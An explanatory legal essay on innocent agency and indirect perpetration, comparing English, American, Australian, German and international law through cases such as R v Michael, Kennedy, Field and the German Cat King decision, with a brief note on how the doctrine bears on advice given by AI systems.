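# Acting through an innocent agent: when giving advice becomes doing harm

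## Who commits the harm when one person acts on another's word

Innocent agency is the criminal law rule that someone who uses a deceived, immature or coerced person to carry out a crime is treated as having committed it. The standard example in English-speaking countries is *R v Michael*, a poisoning case tried at the Central Criminal Court in London in 1840. German law covers the same cases with a wider doctrine, *mittelbare Täterschaft* (indirect perpetration), and the treaty that established the International Criminal Court includes a version of that doctrine.

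Catherine Michael had a nine-month-old son, George, in the care of a nurse named Sarah Stephens. According to Lexplug's *People v. Acosta*, a student summary of Michael's case filed under the wrong name, Michael gave Stephens about an ounce of laudanum (opium dissolved in alcohol), told her it was medicine, and asked her to give George a teaspoonful every night. Michael meant to kill him. Stephens thought he needed no medicine and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Several days later, while she was out, Stephens's five-year-old son found it and gave George a large dose, which killed him. The jury convicted Michael of murder. The trial judge then asked the senior judges whether Michael had "administered" the poison, and they all agreed that she had.

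So the judges decided that the baby's mother, Michael, had killed him, although she was somewhere else at the time and a small boy had given the dose. In legal terms, Michael was a perpetrator, someone who commits the offence as her own. The boy was the intermediary, the one who physically carries out the harmful act, and he was an innocent agent because a child of five who knows nothing about laudanum cannot be guilty of murder. Michael was the person behind him (German lawyers say *Hintermann*), and she committed the offence through him, which is called indirect perpetration.

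The case is a slightly odd founding example because the boy did not act on Michael's word. She lied to the nurse, but the lie failed, and the boy never heard it. The judges therefore had to rely on her continuing murderous intention and on her having put the poison where somebody could give it. Her original plan, in which the nurse believes her and gives the dose, is a better model for thinking about advice.

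### Three versions of the nurse

If Stephens believes the story and gives the teaspoonful, Michael is the perpetrator and Stephens the innocent agent. In *People v Adams* (1846), the New York judge Beardsley cited *Michael* and treated it as settled law that anyone who sends poison for unknowing attendants to give as medicine is guilty of murder if the patient dies. He put children without discretion and the insane in the same position as the deceived attendants. The case before him concerned fraud. Adams had stayed in Ohio while agents in New York City who knew nothing of the scheme used his false pretences to get signatures and large sums of money from a firm there. Beardsley held that Adams had committed the crime in New York and that he alone was guilty, reasoning that it would be absurd to find a crime but no criminal.

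If Stephens knows what is in the bottle and agrees to give it, she is the perpetrator. She would be even if nobody had put her up to it. In *State v. Leak* (1868), the Supreme Court of North Carolina held a hired nurse guilty of murder for giving a baby of about six weeks a lethal dose of laudanum, which she knew was poison. Michael becomes an instigator, because she has brought another person to commit that person's own crime. An instigator is one kind of accessory, the general name for people who are liable because they encouraged or helped someone else's offence. According to Beardsley, the old maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself holds for serious crimes only when the agent is innocent. If the agent is guilty, the agent is the principal offender and the absent instigator is only "an accessory before the fact".

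Whether someone is an instigator or a perpetrator may have little effect on the sentence, since many legal systems allow the same punishment for both. It matters more for whether they are liable at all. An accessory's guilt derives from somebody else's crime, so if the nurse commits no crime, the mother cannot be an accessory. Without the idea of innocent agency, a poisoner could escape liability by lying well enough to keep her helper innocent.

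In a harder case between these two, Stephens notices that the medicine smells of opium, wonders why a healthy baby should need it, and gives it anyway. She has not joined in a murder, but she is not blameless, and in many places she could be charged with manslaughter. She may be both Michael's instrument and a culprit in her own right, and legal systems disagree about how that affects Michael's liability.

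### The default rule: a free and informed act belongs to the person who does it

Most people who act on advice are unlike a deceived nurse. For them the common law presumes, in the best-known formulation, from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, that "the free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first actor of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person means to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act.

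Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer, applied the same thought to advice in a passage that English judges still cite, most recently in the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). I may give you reasons to do something, he wrote, urge you to do it, or tell you that it will benefit you or that it is your duty. This may make you much more likely to do it, but it does not cause you to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. Williams accepted that one can study human behaviour as the effect of causes, according to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical article on the doctrine. But he thought that courts, when they assign blame, should treat an informed adult's decision as the start of a new chain of causes.

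Somebody who only gives advice normally does not commit the resulting harm, because the adviser supplies a reason and the listener decides what to do with it. If what the listener does is a crime, the adviser may still be liable as an accessory. Williams thought the category of accessory existed for this purpose, and *Causing trouble* (2007), a New Zealand legal commentary, quotes his summary: "Principals cause, accomplices encourage (or otherwise influence) or help." If urging counted as causing, every instigator would be a principal, and the distinction between principals and accomplices would disappear.

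The rule protects people who do much more than advise. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, decided by the House of Lords in 2007, Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin for Marco Bosque, who lived in the same hostel, and handed him the loaded syringe. Bosque injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the injection, because Bosque had a choice and knew what he was doing. They also held that a supplier in such a case is never guilty of manslaughter if the user is a fully informed and responsible adult. Someone who only talks to such a user about heroin does less than Kennedy did, and so is very unlikely to be guilty either.

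But the same judgment lists exceptions: the young, people who are not fully responsible for their actions, the vulnerable, and cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Comparing that list with the nurse and the five-year-old shows that innocent agency begins roughly where the default rule stops applying. An intermediary's lack of knowledge, maturity, sanity or freedom stops their act from being the fresh start that Williams described.

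In *Field*, English judges had to say precisely how much a person must know for a decision to be informed. Benjamin Field had pretended to love Peter Farquhar, 69, to inherit from him, and on the jury's findings he gave Farquhar strong whisky hoping it would kill him. Farquhar died, probably from the whisky combined with a sedative called Dalmane. The trial judge had told the jury that giving him the drink could count as a cause of death unless Farquhar knew it was meant to kill him. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the murder conviction because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and chose to drink it. The judges found no material difference on that point between Field and the supplier in *Kennedy*.

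One issue in *R v Field* (2026), argued in the UK Supreme Court that October, was whether the justices should reconsider *Kennedy*. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* reported that all five justices agreed the trial judge's directions were wrong in law. Lord Leggatt said that whether a decision to drink is informed does not depend on what the person supplying the drink intends. Field now faces a retrial. The lower court had already said it would be ordinary murder if Field secretly gave Farquhar the sedative, intending him to drink whisky on top of it and die. Farquhar's choice to drink would not be fully informed, because he would not know how dangerous the sedative had made the whisky.

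Advice may become an act of harm when the adviser hides what the listener is really doing or how dangerous it is, but hiding a wish to see the listener harmed is not enough by itself. Similarly, Stephens would have been Michael's instrument because Michael lied to her about what was in the bottle. Had Stephens known it was poison and given it to the child, she would have been a murderer even if she misunderstood why Michael wanted the child dead.

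Some dispute that responsibility should depend so heavily on whether the last actor was free and informed. *Kennedy* involved a drug user wanting his next dose, and *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds it strange to treat him as a model of free choice when philosophers use the addict as a stock example of the opposite. The article also points to decisions that this test does not explain. A police officer who returns fire at a gunman and kills the person the gunman is using as a shield acts deliberately and knows the situation, and may even be liable for negligence, yet courts still hold the gunman responsible for the death. They also hold an attacker responsible for killing a stabbing victim who made a considered choice to refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds.

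These are serious objections to the formula as a complete theory of causation. They are weaker objections to applying it to advisers, because in both examples the first actor used violence that forced others to respond, whereas someone who merely says "you should do this" forces nobody to respond. The harder challenge is that one person may be causally responsible for harm because he manipulated another into doing it, whatever the rules on accessories provide. The article deliberately leaves this possibility open at the outset.

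### Five ways of writing the rule

The texts below describe indirect perpetration in quite different words. Three are national laws in force in Germany, Australia and the federal courts of the United States. The Model Penal Code is the American Law Institute's template for the American states, and the Rome Statute governs the International Criminal Court.

| Rule | Key words | Must the intermediary be innocent? |
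|---|---|---|
| German Criminal Code, section 25(1) | commits the offence "himself or through another" (translated) | The text leaves this open |
| Australian Criminal Code, section 11.3 | "procures conduct of another person" | No, despite the heading "Innocent agency" |
| 18 U.S.C. 2(b) | "willfully causes an act to be done" | The text leaves this open |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.06(2)(a) | "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct" | Yes |
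| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(a) | "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" | No |

The German and Rome texts use the verb "commit", so the person behind the act does what the offence forbids. The Australian and American texts make a person liable for procuring or causing someone else's conduct. In practice, that wording leads courts back to the default rule, since on the orthodox view nobody causes another person's free and informed act.

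*Innocent agency*, a guide for practitioners from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, illustrates the link with the example of a drunk driver. A passenger who keeps buying drinks for a driver who knows what he is drinking aids and abets the offence of driving under the influence. If the passenger secretly laces the drinks and the driver does not know he is drunk, the passenger has procured the offence, even if the amount of alcohol is the same. In the guide's other example, A tricks B into fetching another person's goods from a storeroom. A is a thief when B collects them, and the result is the same if A uses threats instead of a trick.

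The texts treat the case differently if the nurse is suspicious. Under the Rome Statute, Michael could be treated as a perpetrator even if the nurse were guilty, though the International Criminal Court would have no jurisdiction over a single domestic murder. In Australia, the prosecution would have to prove that Michael procured the nurse's conduct, but not that the nurse was innocent; the Attorney-General's Department says the rule's name misleadingly suggests that she must be. The Model Penal Code has the narrowest rule. A nurse guilty of manslaughter might still be "innocent" of murder, but a defence lawyer would certainly argue otherwise, and the prosecution might have to rely on the Code's separate rules for accomplices. In Germany, the brief wording of section 25(1) does not resolve the question, which has been left to judges and scholars.

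Section 11.3 applies only if the conduct would have been an offence had the procurer engaged in it. An outsider who threatens a public official into abusing his office is therefore not liable under this section, because only officials can commit that offence. The American federal text does cover the outsider, because it applies to an act that would be an offence if performed "by him or another".

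### The questions in order

An AI system that produces only text can injure someone's body or property only if a person reads the text and acts on it. If that reader is a free and informed adult, the default rule treats the act as the reader's own. But if she knows only what the system has told her, whether she was informed depends on the text.

A judge has to work through the same questions whether the adviser is a person or a computer program. Taking them in order saves effort because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

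1. What did the intermediary lack? If she had the relevant knowledge, was mature and sane, and was free to refuse, the default rule applies and the adviser is normally an accessory at most.
2. What did the person behind know and control? A pharmacist who mislabels a bottle by accident leaves the nurse just as ignorant as Michael did, and is not using her to kill anyone. German lawyers ask whether the person behind had *Tatherrschaft*, control over the act.
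3. Is the intermediary also to blame? The suspicious nurse belongs here.
4. Is the intermediary the victim? Bosque committed no crime by injecting himself, so Kennedy could not be an accessory to one, and the whole case turned on whether Kennedy was a perpetrator.
5. What kind of information did the person behind use? Michael told a flat lie. Other advisers keep silent, apply pressure, or say only true things chosen so that the listener draws a conclusion that the full evidence does not support.

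## What the intermediary lacked and what the person behind controlled

German law students learn to start with the person who carried out the act. Koch (2008), in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB*, a student guide to indirect perpetration, has them ask whether that person is guilty of the offence. If she is, indirect perpetration is usually ruled out. If she is not, they ask what she lacked, and whether the person behind controlled events because of it. Kunovic, Thomas and Wenger, in *Fall 12 Lösungsvorschlag*, a model answer for a university course, give the same test, in which the intermediary has a "defect" and the person behind dominates the act by exploiting it.

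Common-law judges seldom separate the two steps, and they speak of causing or procuring where German lawyers speak of control. The results are much the same in clear cases.

### Ignorance

The most familiar defect is ignorance of a fact. In *Saunders and Archer*, an English case of the 1570s, John Saunders wanted to kill his wife and, on Alexander Archer's advice, gave her a poisoned roasted apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders said that apples were bad for small children but did not reveal that this one was poisoned, and the girl ate it and died. The judges held him guilty of murdering his daughter. His wife had handed over the apple, but she did not know it was poisoned, and he could have stopped her by telling her. Archer was not an accessory to this murder, because he had advised killing the wife, not the child.

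A buyer can also be an instrument. In *Victor Ray McAlevy v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, a 2004 appeal decision reproduced on FindLaw, McAlevy claimed to have his uncle's permission to get rid of farm equipment that belonged to a relative. He sold some of it to Daniel Swain, a former employer, for about $400. When Swain rang to ask him to help collect it, McAlevy said he had to be elsewhere and told Swain to go ahead. Larceny requires somebody to carry the goods away, and McAlevy had not moved anything, but the judges attributed Swain's carrying to him. They saw no legal difference between this and a thief removing the equipment himself before selling it.

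Swain thought he was doing something entirely harmless, but an intermediary can know more than that and still be another person's instrument. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes an online guide to proving international crimes, quotes an example from the legal scholar Elies van Sliedregt in which a superior sends a pilot to drop poisoned bombs and assures him that they are "clean". The pilot knows that bombs kill people, but he does not know about the poison, which is what makes this the war crime of employing poisoned weapons. He is therefore the superior's instrument for that crime.

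Ignorance can also concern a legal fact. A Wisconsin statute punished anyone who conveyed land with intent to defraud, knowing that somebody else had a claim on it (an "incumbrance"). In the nineteenth-century case *State v Hunkins*, Aurelia Hunkins signed the deed without knowing about the fraud. The defendant knew all about it but had not signed the deed. Writing for the majority of the state's supreme court, Judge Winslow held that the defendant had conveyed the land through her, because otherwise a dishonest seller could evade the statute by first putting the land in an innocent person's name. Judge Pinney wrote an opposing opinion.

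A false belief about the reasons for acting is different from a false belief about the act. In one of Koch's examples, X falsely tells the hot-tempered Y that Z has been harassing Y's wife, and Y beats Z up. Y would not have done it without the lie, but he knows he is beating a man, and the law would not allow that even if the story were true. On the usual German view X is therefore only an instigator, although Koch notes that at least one textbook writer would treat him as an indirect perpetrator. Most bad advice is probably of this kind, since advisers lie about the reasons for an act at least as often as they lie about the act itself.

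Someone may know all the facts and still be wrong about whether the law permits an act. In Germany, such a mistake excuses a person who could not have avoided it. Koch imagines a criminal law professor who cannot mark his exam papers because the child next door is too noisy. He lies to the father, saying that parents still have a legal right to beat their children, and the father beats the child. Courts almost never accept a mistake of law as unavoidable for ordinary crimes such as assault. Koch considers the father's mistake unavoidable because he was entitled to rely on a criminal law professor, so the professor commits the assault through him.

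The father's innocence in this example depends on the adviser's standing. If a man in a bar had told him the same thing, the father would be guilty, because he ought to have checked. English and American courts seldom excuse ignorance of the law, so they would have trouble treating him as innocent even though he relied on a professor.

### Childhood, insanity and coercion

Children and mentally ill people often know what they are physically doing but may be unable to see that it is wrong, or to act on that understanding. In Germany, criminal responsibility begins at age 14, and courts assess insanity case by case.

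In Koch's example of a child agent, a headmaster wants to help an 11-year-old pupil. He hands back her test with a sheet of answers and asks her to correct it, so that he can raise her mark from a 5, a fail, to a 2, which is good. In the legal sense, she forges a document, and he commits the forgery through her. In Koch's example of insanity, a person who gets a mentally ill man to break a neighbour's window is the one who commits criminal damage. Australian law reaches the same result. The Attorney-General's Department cites *Matusevich*, a 1977 High Court decision, for extending innocent agency to agents excused by insanity.

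Someone acting under threat may be an adult of sound mind who knows all the facts and hates what he is doing. He lacks only the freedom to refuse. The Australian guide's example of the goods fetched from a storeroom therefore applies whether the person fetching them was threatened or tricked.

The threat has to be serious. Elsewhere the guide uses the phrase "threats amounting to duress", and German lawyers commonly look to the rule that excuses people who break the law to avert an immediate danger to life, limb or liberty. If the threat is less serious, the pressured person remains responsible and the person who applied the pressure is an instigator. An employee who falsifies accounts to avoid a year of unpleasant treatment by his manager faced a bad choice, but he was still legally expected to refuse.

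### What the person behind must know, cause and control

A pharmacist who mislabels a bottle by accident lacks the mental element of murder. Under section 11.3 of the Australian Criminal Code, the person behind must have the fault element for each physical element of the crime, just as if he were committing it himself. McAlevy, for instance, had to intend that the owner would lose the equipment permanently.

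Koch adds a second mental requirement, that the person behind must know the circumstances that give him control. To meet both requirements, a doctor who hands a nurse a syringe of poison and calls it a painkiller must intend the patient's death and know that the nurse believes him.

He must also bring about what the intermediary does. The Australian Code expresses this with the word "procures", and the Attorney-General's Department reads it as intentionally causing the other person's conduct. Its guide quotes a summary by the English criminal lawyer J. C. Smith, who distinguished the neighbouring terms by whether they require causation and whether they require "consensus", a meeting of minds. On his account:

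- procuring requires causation but no consensus;
- abetting and counselling require consensus but no causation;
- aiding requires actual assistance, and neither of the others.

An innocent agent does not share the plan, so there is no meeting of minds and the responsibility of the person behind must rest on causation alone. The guide concedes that the Australian cases leave these distinctions unclear. Smith's version at least explains why the intermediary's defect matters so much to common-law lawyers, because under the default rule the person behind cannot have caused her act unless she has such a defect.

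The person behind can carry out part of the crime personally and use an innocent agent for the rest. In another of the guide's examples, A posts a fraudulent order for goods and sends an unwitting helper to pick them up. A's deception and the helper's collection of the goods together make up A's offence of obtaining by deception.

German law requires the person behind to control the crime, not just cause it, because an instigator also causes the crime in the ordinary sense of the word. Koch follows the criminal lawyer Claus Roxin in distinguishing control through superior knowledge, through coercion, and through an organisation that reliably carries out the person's orders. The third form is the doubtful one, because the people who carry out the orders are usually guilty themselves.

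Superior knowledge means that one person knows more than the other about a particular situation. McAlevy had no special expertise, but he knew who owned the tillers and Swain did not. A toxicologist who gives honest advice knows far more than his listener, but he does not control her, because he is not exploiting any gap in what she knows about her own act.

### An uncle, a nephew and a kitchen knife

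In decision 5 StR 200/23 of 13 September 2023, the German Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2023), held that a person who talks a child under 14 into a crime does not control it merely because the child can never be guilty. Most German scholars had concluded that this was enough for control.

In April 2018 a woman fled with her children to a women's refuge because she feared another sexual assault by her brother-in-law. A few days later her 11-year-old son left to stay with his father for some weeks. At the end of the month the uncle collected the boy by car and asked him to kill his mother once he was back at the refuge. The boy was to fetch a sharp knife from the kitchen in the evening, when she was asleep. The uncle said she had done "bad things" and showed him a video of a man stabbing somebody. He told the boy that he was too small to be punished, but that he himself would go to prison.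 In return he promised the boy sweets, some confiscated toys and a motorcycle.

The boy pretended to agree because he feared he would otherwise not be allowed to see his mother again. The uncle drove him back to his father's flat and never contacted him about it afterwards. When the boy rejoined his mother in July, he told her immediately.

The regional court in Kiel convicted the uncle of attempted murder through the boy, but the BGH changed the verdict to attempted instigation of murder. It held that a person who prompts a child's crime is an indirect perpetrator only if he actually controls the course of events. That depends above all on whether the particular child is mature enough to see that the particular act is wrong and to behave accordingly. A child's age is evidence that he is not. The judges expected that in the great majority of cases the child would lack the necessary maturity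 and the adult would have control, but they refused to make this an automatic rule.

The judges based their main argument on the wording and history of the Criminal Code. Instigation requires the other person to commit an intentional and unlawful act, but that person need not be guilty. Until 1943 the Code required a punishable act. The legislator dropped this requirement partly out of concern that people who helped a mentally ill offender might go free. By then German courts had long recognised indirect perpetration through people who could not be guilty. If every such case had already counted as indirect perpetration, the change would have been pointless. The age limit of 14 determines whether a court may punish the child, and the judges found nothing in it about how much influence an adult has over him.

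The uncle had not tried to disguise the wrong. He had told the boy that the same act would send an adult to prison, and the wrong of killing one's own mother is obvious even to an 11-year-old. Their contact was brief. He had suggested an evening and a kitchen knife but left the date and the details to the boy. The killing was to happen in a place the uncle did not know and could not influence.

The last of these findings are the strongest. The remark about prison is more ambiguous than the judges allowed, because the uncle also told the boy that he was too young to be punished, and was plainly relying on that. A man who offers a child a motorcycle for killing his mother may also be counting on the child not to weigh the reward properly against the killing. But once the boy went home, the uncle could do nothing to make him kill, and the boy held no false belief that would have led him to do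 it.

Sinn's commentary on the decision, *BGH, Beschl. v. 13.9.2023 − 5 StR 200/23* (2024), notes that the BGH had never ruled on the question before. Bode (2024) writes that the judges departed from the prevailing scholarly opinion, although Germany's former supreme court, the Reichsgericht, had already thought it possible to instigate a child. Koch defended the prevailing opinion in 2008 on the ground of legal certainty, arguing that the Code draws a clear line at 14 and that courts had no reason to look beyond it. Losing that certainty is a real drawback of the new rule, because judges must now estimate a particular child's maturity, often years after the event, though German law already requires them to do this for defendants aged 14 to 17.

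### When the attempt begins

A second reason the uncle could not be guilty of attempted murder through the boy is that, under his own plan, the attempt had not started. Someone who works through another person may have nothing left to do once he finishes talking, so courts have to decide whether the talking already counted as the attempt.

For the BGH, an attempt normally begins when the person behind has finished influencing the intermediary and releases her, believing that she will act within a short time. If she is to act only much later, or if it is uncertain whether and when the influence will take effect, he has only prepared the offence, and the attempt begins when she herself sets about the act. The underlying question is whether the victim is already in danger under the plan or whether the danger still depends on what the intermediary may later decide.

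On this rule, Catherine Michael's attempt would have begun when she handed over the laudanum with instructions to give a dose every night. The boy, by contrast, was not due back at the refuge for some days and was then to decide for himself when to act. An adviser who plants a false belief and only hopes the listener will someday act on it is in the uncle's position.

German law punishes attempted instigation of the most serious crimes, even if the other person never does anything. Scholars disagree about whether this rule also covers someone who plans to commit the crime through an innocent instrument and has not reached the stage of an attempt. If it does not, treating the uncle as the would-be perpetrator might, oddly, have meant acquitting him on this charge. The BGH did not have to decide the question because it had classified him as a would-be instigator. His total sentence of three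 years and nine months, which also covered three assaults, stayed the same.

### If the intermediary learns the truth, or the person behind changes his mind

The model answer by Kunovic and colleagues deals with a case in which A puts poison in T's porridge, expecting F to feed it to T unknowingly. F notices the poison but feeds T the porridge anyway, and T dies. F had no defect when she acted, so she is fully responsible for the killing, and A did not commit the completed crime through her.

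A has still done something very serious, but it is hard to classify. Hefendehl and Abraham (2023), in *Fall 3 Lösungshinweise*, another set of model answers, favour convicting such a person both of attempting to commit the crime through another and of instigating the crime that the other completed. Convicting him only of the attempt would leave out the death, and instigation alone would not cover his plan to be the killer himself.

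Anthony Pinkstone, an Australian drug dealer, argued that a similar change of hands made him guilty only of attempting to supply a drug, which carried half the maximum sentence of actual supply. In October 1999 he sent a box from Sydney to Perth with the airline Ansett. Inside was a safe containing 725 grams of methylamphetamine. A police officer in an Ansett uniform gave the box to a man named Yanko, who had come to collect it. Pinkstone accepted that the unsuspecting airline was his innocent agent, but he argued that the police were not.

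In the High Court of Australia's *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Heydon accepted part of this argument. If the prosecution had needed to prove delivery, and if the police had taken the box over from the airline, Ansett, the police's act would not have been Pinkstone's, because they were acting independently of him even though they were doing what he wanted. The argument still failed, because it was far from clear that Ansett had ever given up possession, and because the drug statute defined "supply" to include sending, which Pinkstone and Ansett had together done before any officer touched the box.

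The person behind cannot easily withdraw. Student Law Notes' *White v Ridley (1978) 140 CLR 342* describes a man who arranged for an airline to carry drugs into Australia, then tried to stop the shipment and failed. The High Court upheld his conviction. Justice Gibbs reasoned that a person who wants to withdraw must do what he reasonably can to undo the effect of his earlier actions.

Telling a guilty accomplice clearly not to go ahead at least leaves the decision with someone who understands it. An innocent carrier who is asked to hold a box doesn't know why it matters and may treat the request as routine paperwork. Only the sender knows that a crime is under way, so to stop it he may have to reveal what is in the box, which he will be very reluctant to do.

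### Crimes that nobody can commit through another person

Some offences, which German lawyers call own-hand offences, require the offender to act in person. Koch's list includes perjury, incest, drunk driving and a judge's deliberate perversion of justice. Someone who threatens a judge with death to obtain a wrongful verdict is therefore an instigator of the judge's offence, not its perpetrator.

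If A deceives an honest witness into swearing to something false, A is guilty of neither perjury nor instigating it. Instigation requires an intentional offence, and the witness did not intend to lie. A also cannot commit perjury through her, because he swore nothing himself. German law covers this case with a separate offence of causing another person to give false testimony.

Legal systems also differ on which offences a person can commit through someone else. Under the Australian Code, a passenger who secretly laces a driver's drinks commits the drink-driving offence through the driver. In Germany he cannot commit that offence through the driver, though he may well be guilty of something else.

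Other offences are open only to people with a particular status or power. This is why an outsider who threatens a public official escapes section 11.3, and it was also the ground of Pinney's dissent in *Hunkins*. Pinney accepted that someone who commits a crime through an innocent agent is a principal, but only if that person is legally capable of committing the crime. The defendant had no title to the land and therefore could not convey it, honestly or otherwise. Pinney called the fraud "most reprehensible" but thought that only the legislature could make it an offence under the statute. Winslow was more convincing about the statute's purpose, but Pinney was more convincing about the meaning of "convey", and in criminal law a statute's wording should usually prevail over its purpose.

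English courts faced a much graver version of the problem in *Cogan and Leak*. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, the two men had been out drinking, and back at the house Leak told his wife that she would have to submit to Cogan. He watched while Cogan had intercourse with her and she sobbed. Cogan claimed he had believed that she consented. The trial court convicted him of rape because his belief was unreasonable, and convicted Leak of aiding and abetting him.

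The House of Lords then decided, in *Morgan*, that even an unreasonable belief in consent was a defence if the man honestly held it. The Court of Appeal therefore quashed Cogan's conviction in 1975. *Regina v Cogan and Another*, a case summary, calls this an acquittal, but the jury had found him guilty. The judges upheld Leak's conviction for assisting the rape, although nobody else was guilty of it, because his wife had not consented, Leak knew it, and he had used Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

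Lawyers still disagree about what made Leak guilty. One explanation is that he was an accessory to a wrongful act by someone who had a defence. In the law reporters' index, ICLR's entry for *R v Cogan* refers to a practitioners' textbook that lists the case under accessories without a principal. The other explanation is that Leak committed rape himself, through Cogan as an innocent agent. But English law at the time did not allow a husband to be convicted of raping his wife, so Leak could not have committed the offence in person. The Attorney-General's Department says that section 11.3 implicitly rejects the decision on this point, because it requires the procurer to be someone for whom the conduct would have been an offence.

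The House of Lords abolished the husband's immunity in *R v R* (1991), as the case summary *H has no right to sexual intercourse with W* records, so Leak's status as a husband is no longer an objection. It is still strange to say that one man had intercourse by means of another man's body. The Attorney-General's Department notes that this difficulty disappears where a statute defines rape as causing the sexual penetration of another person without consent, because a person can cause that through somebody else.

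### Common mistakes in applying the tests

In the uncle's case, the BGH corrected the mistake of inferring control from the intermediary's innocence. The same mistake is easy to make with deceived adults. Suppose A gives false evidence against his enemy, and the court believes him and sends the man to prison. The judges are innocent and lack a crucial fact, and most German scholars conclude that A has unlawfully imprisoned his enemy through them.

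Koch disagrees because a criminal court has a duty to investigate the truth and weighs the evidence for itself, so A influences its decision without controlling it. He would decide differently if A lied to a police officer to get someone arrested, because the officer needs only strong grounds for suspicion and has no duty to establish the whole truth first. So for Koch it matters whether the deceived person was responsible for checking what she was told. The majority replies that A planned for the checking to fail, and it did.

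The word "agent" can also mislead, because it suggests somebody who works for the person behind, and some American courts read it that way. In 1942 the Supreme Court of Louisiana refused to attribute a buyer's removal of goods to the false seller, because the buyer had been acting on his own account. The same court later described that decision as no longer persuasive, and the Virginia judges in *McAlevy* declined to follow it. They relied on *Bailey*, an earlier Virginia case in which a man engineered a confrontation between the police and someone he had been arguing with, and the police shot the other man dead. The court held Bailey guilty of manslaughter, with the police as his innocent agents, and called it irrelevant that the officers did not work for him or share his aims.

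Hindsight also misleads people, because the person behind is judged on the situation as he understood it. The boy in the BGH's case never meant to hurt his mother, so nobody controlled him, but the judges still had to ask whether the uncle would have controlled him if events had gone as the uncle imagined.

The opposite misunderstanding occurs if a doctor hands a nurse a lethal syringe, wrongly believing that she has guessed what is in it and is willing to help. She injects it unknowingly and the patient dies. The doctor does not know that she is deceived, so on Koch's test he lacks the knowledge that would make him an indirect perpetrator, even though the case looks from outside like the standard one of a doctor using a deceived nurse. He has not instigated a completed killing either, because the nurse did not intend one. That leaves only attempted instigation under German law, although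 the patient died as the doctor intended.

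## When the intermediary is also to blame

The case of the nurse who smells opium in the medicine and gives it anyway is easier than it looks. She does not intend the baby's death, so German lawyers would hold Catherine Michael guilty of murder committed through the nurse, and the nurse guilty of negligent killing. Few people object to treating someone as both the instrument of a serious crime and the perpetrator of a lesser one.

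The dispute is about intermediaries who are themselves guilty of the crime that the person behind them wants committed. Most people who commit a crime on someone's advice are in this position, since they are sane adults who know what they are doing. If the person behind them still counts as a perpetrator, German lawyers call him the "perpetrator behind the perpetrator" (*Täter hinter dem Täter*).

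The BGH (1994) reviewed its case law and found that some judgments had defined an indirect perpetrator as someone who acts through a person who is not himself a perpetrator, although the definition had not affected the outcome of those cases. Other judgments had convicted the person behind a responsible actor without explaining why. The court explained such a conviction in 1988, in a case involving a supposed demon.

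### The Cat King

Kretschmer (2020) reprints the court's statement of the facts in *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)*. The three defendants, a woman, H, and two men, P and R, lived together in what the court called a "neurotic" web of relationships. R was easily influenced, and *Katzenkönig-Fall (BGHSt. 35, 347)*, a teaching outline from FU Berlin, mentions that he was a police officer.

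At first, H and P deceived R only to amuse themselves. They persuaded him that pimps and gangsters were threatening H, which made him her protector. Then they used stage tricks and mystical rituals, and pretended to have hypnotic and clairvoyant powers, to convince him that a Cat King had embodied evil for thousands of years and threatened the world. R's critical faculties were limited, and because he loved H he tried hard to believe her. He came to think it was his calling to fight the Cat King alongside H and P. On their orders he passed tests of courage, accepted Catholic baptism and swore eternal loyalty to H.

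In mid-1986 H learned that a former boyfriend had married. Out of hatred and jealousy she decided to have R kill the man's wife, and P, who wanted to be rid of a rival, tacitly agreed. H told R that he had made so many mistakes that the Cat King was demanding this woman as a human sacrifice. She said that if he did not kill her soon, he would have to leave H, and the Cat King would destroy humanity, or at least millions of people.

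R saw that this would be murder and tried to get out of it by citing the commandment against killing. H and P told him that the commandment did not apply to them, because they had a divine mission to save mankind. He had to swear by Jesus that he would kill, and H warned him that breaking the oath would damn his soul for ever. His conscience still troubled him, but he weighed the one woman's life against the millions he thought he could save.

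Late in the evening of 30 July 1986, R went to the woman's flower shop and pretended he wanted to buy roses. He stabbed her from behind in the neck, face and body with a knife that P had given him for the purpose. When people came to help her, he ran away, because his instructions were to escape unrecognised. He expected her to die, but she survived. The regional court sentenced R to nine years in prison and ordered him into a psychiatric hospital. H and P received life sentences for attempted murder.

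### Why the policeman was guilty

R could not rely on self-defence or the defence of others, because the woman was not attacking anybody and he knew it. He could not rely on necessity either, because there was no Cat King and therefore no danger. German law often spares someone who acts on a false belief that would have justified the act if true. R did believe in the danger, but even a real danger would not have justified him, because German law does not let anyone kill an innocent person to save others, however many they are. The BGH concluded that R's relevant mistake was about what the law permits.

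As with the father who relied on the law professor, the next question was whether R could have avoided the mistake. According to a passage in TU Dresden's collection of extracts from judgments, people must strain their conscience to find out whether an act is wrong, and how hard they must try depends on the circumstances and on their way of life and occupation. The court held that R could have avoided his mistake, so he remained guilty, though an avoidable mistake of law allows a milder sentence.

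Kretschmer thinks this analysis goes wrong at the start, and he tests it by imagining a Cat King who demands only that R destroy a painting. German law allows someone to damage property to save lives, so on the BGH's reasoning R would have been mistaken only about the facts and would have gone unpunished. Kretschmer finds that absurd. He argues that a secular legal system should give no weight to superstition, just as it does not punish people who try to kill by witchcraft. In his view, R's only deficiency was a reduced capacity for responsibility. On either view R was guilty to some degree, so the question about H and P remains.

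### Why the people behind him were perpetrators

The BGH called this an "open question of evaluation" and refused to settle it by a fixed rule. It did not treat R's ability to avoid his mistake as decisive, because someone who makes an avoidable mistake fails to see the wrong just as much as someone who makes an unavoidable one. The court looked instead at the kind of mistake, how far it reached and how intensely the person behind the act had influenced the other. In its view, a person commits a killing through another at least where he deliberately creates the other's mistake and uses it to set off and steer events as he wishes, which makes the other a tool despite his own guilt.

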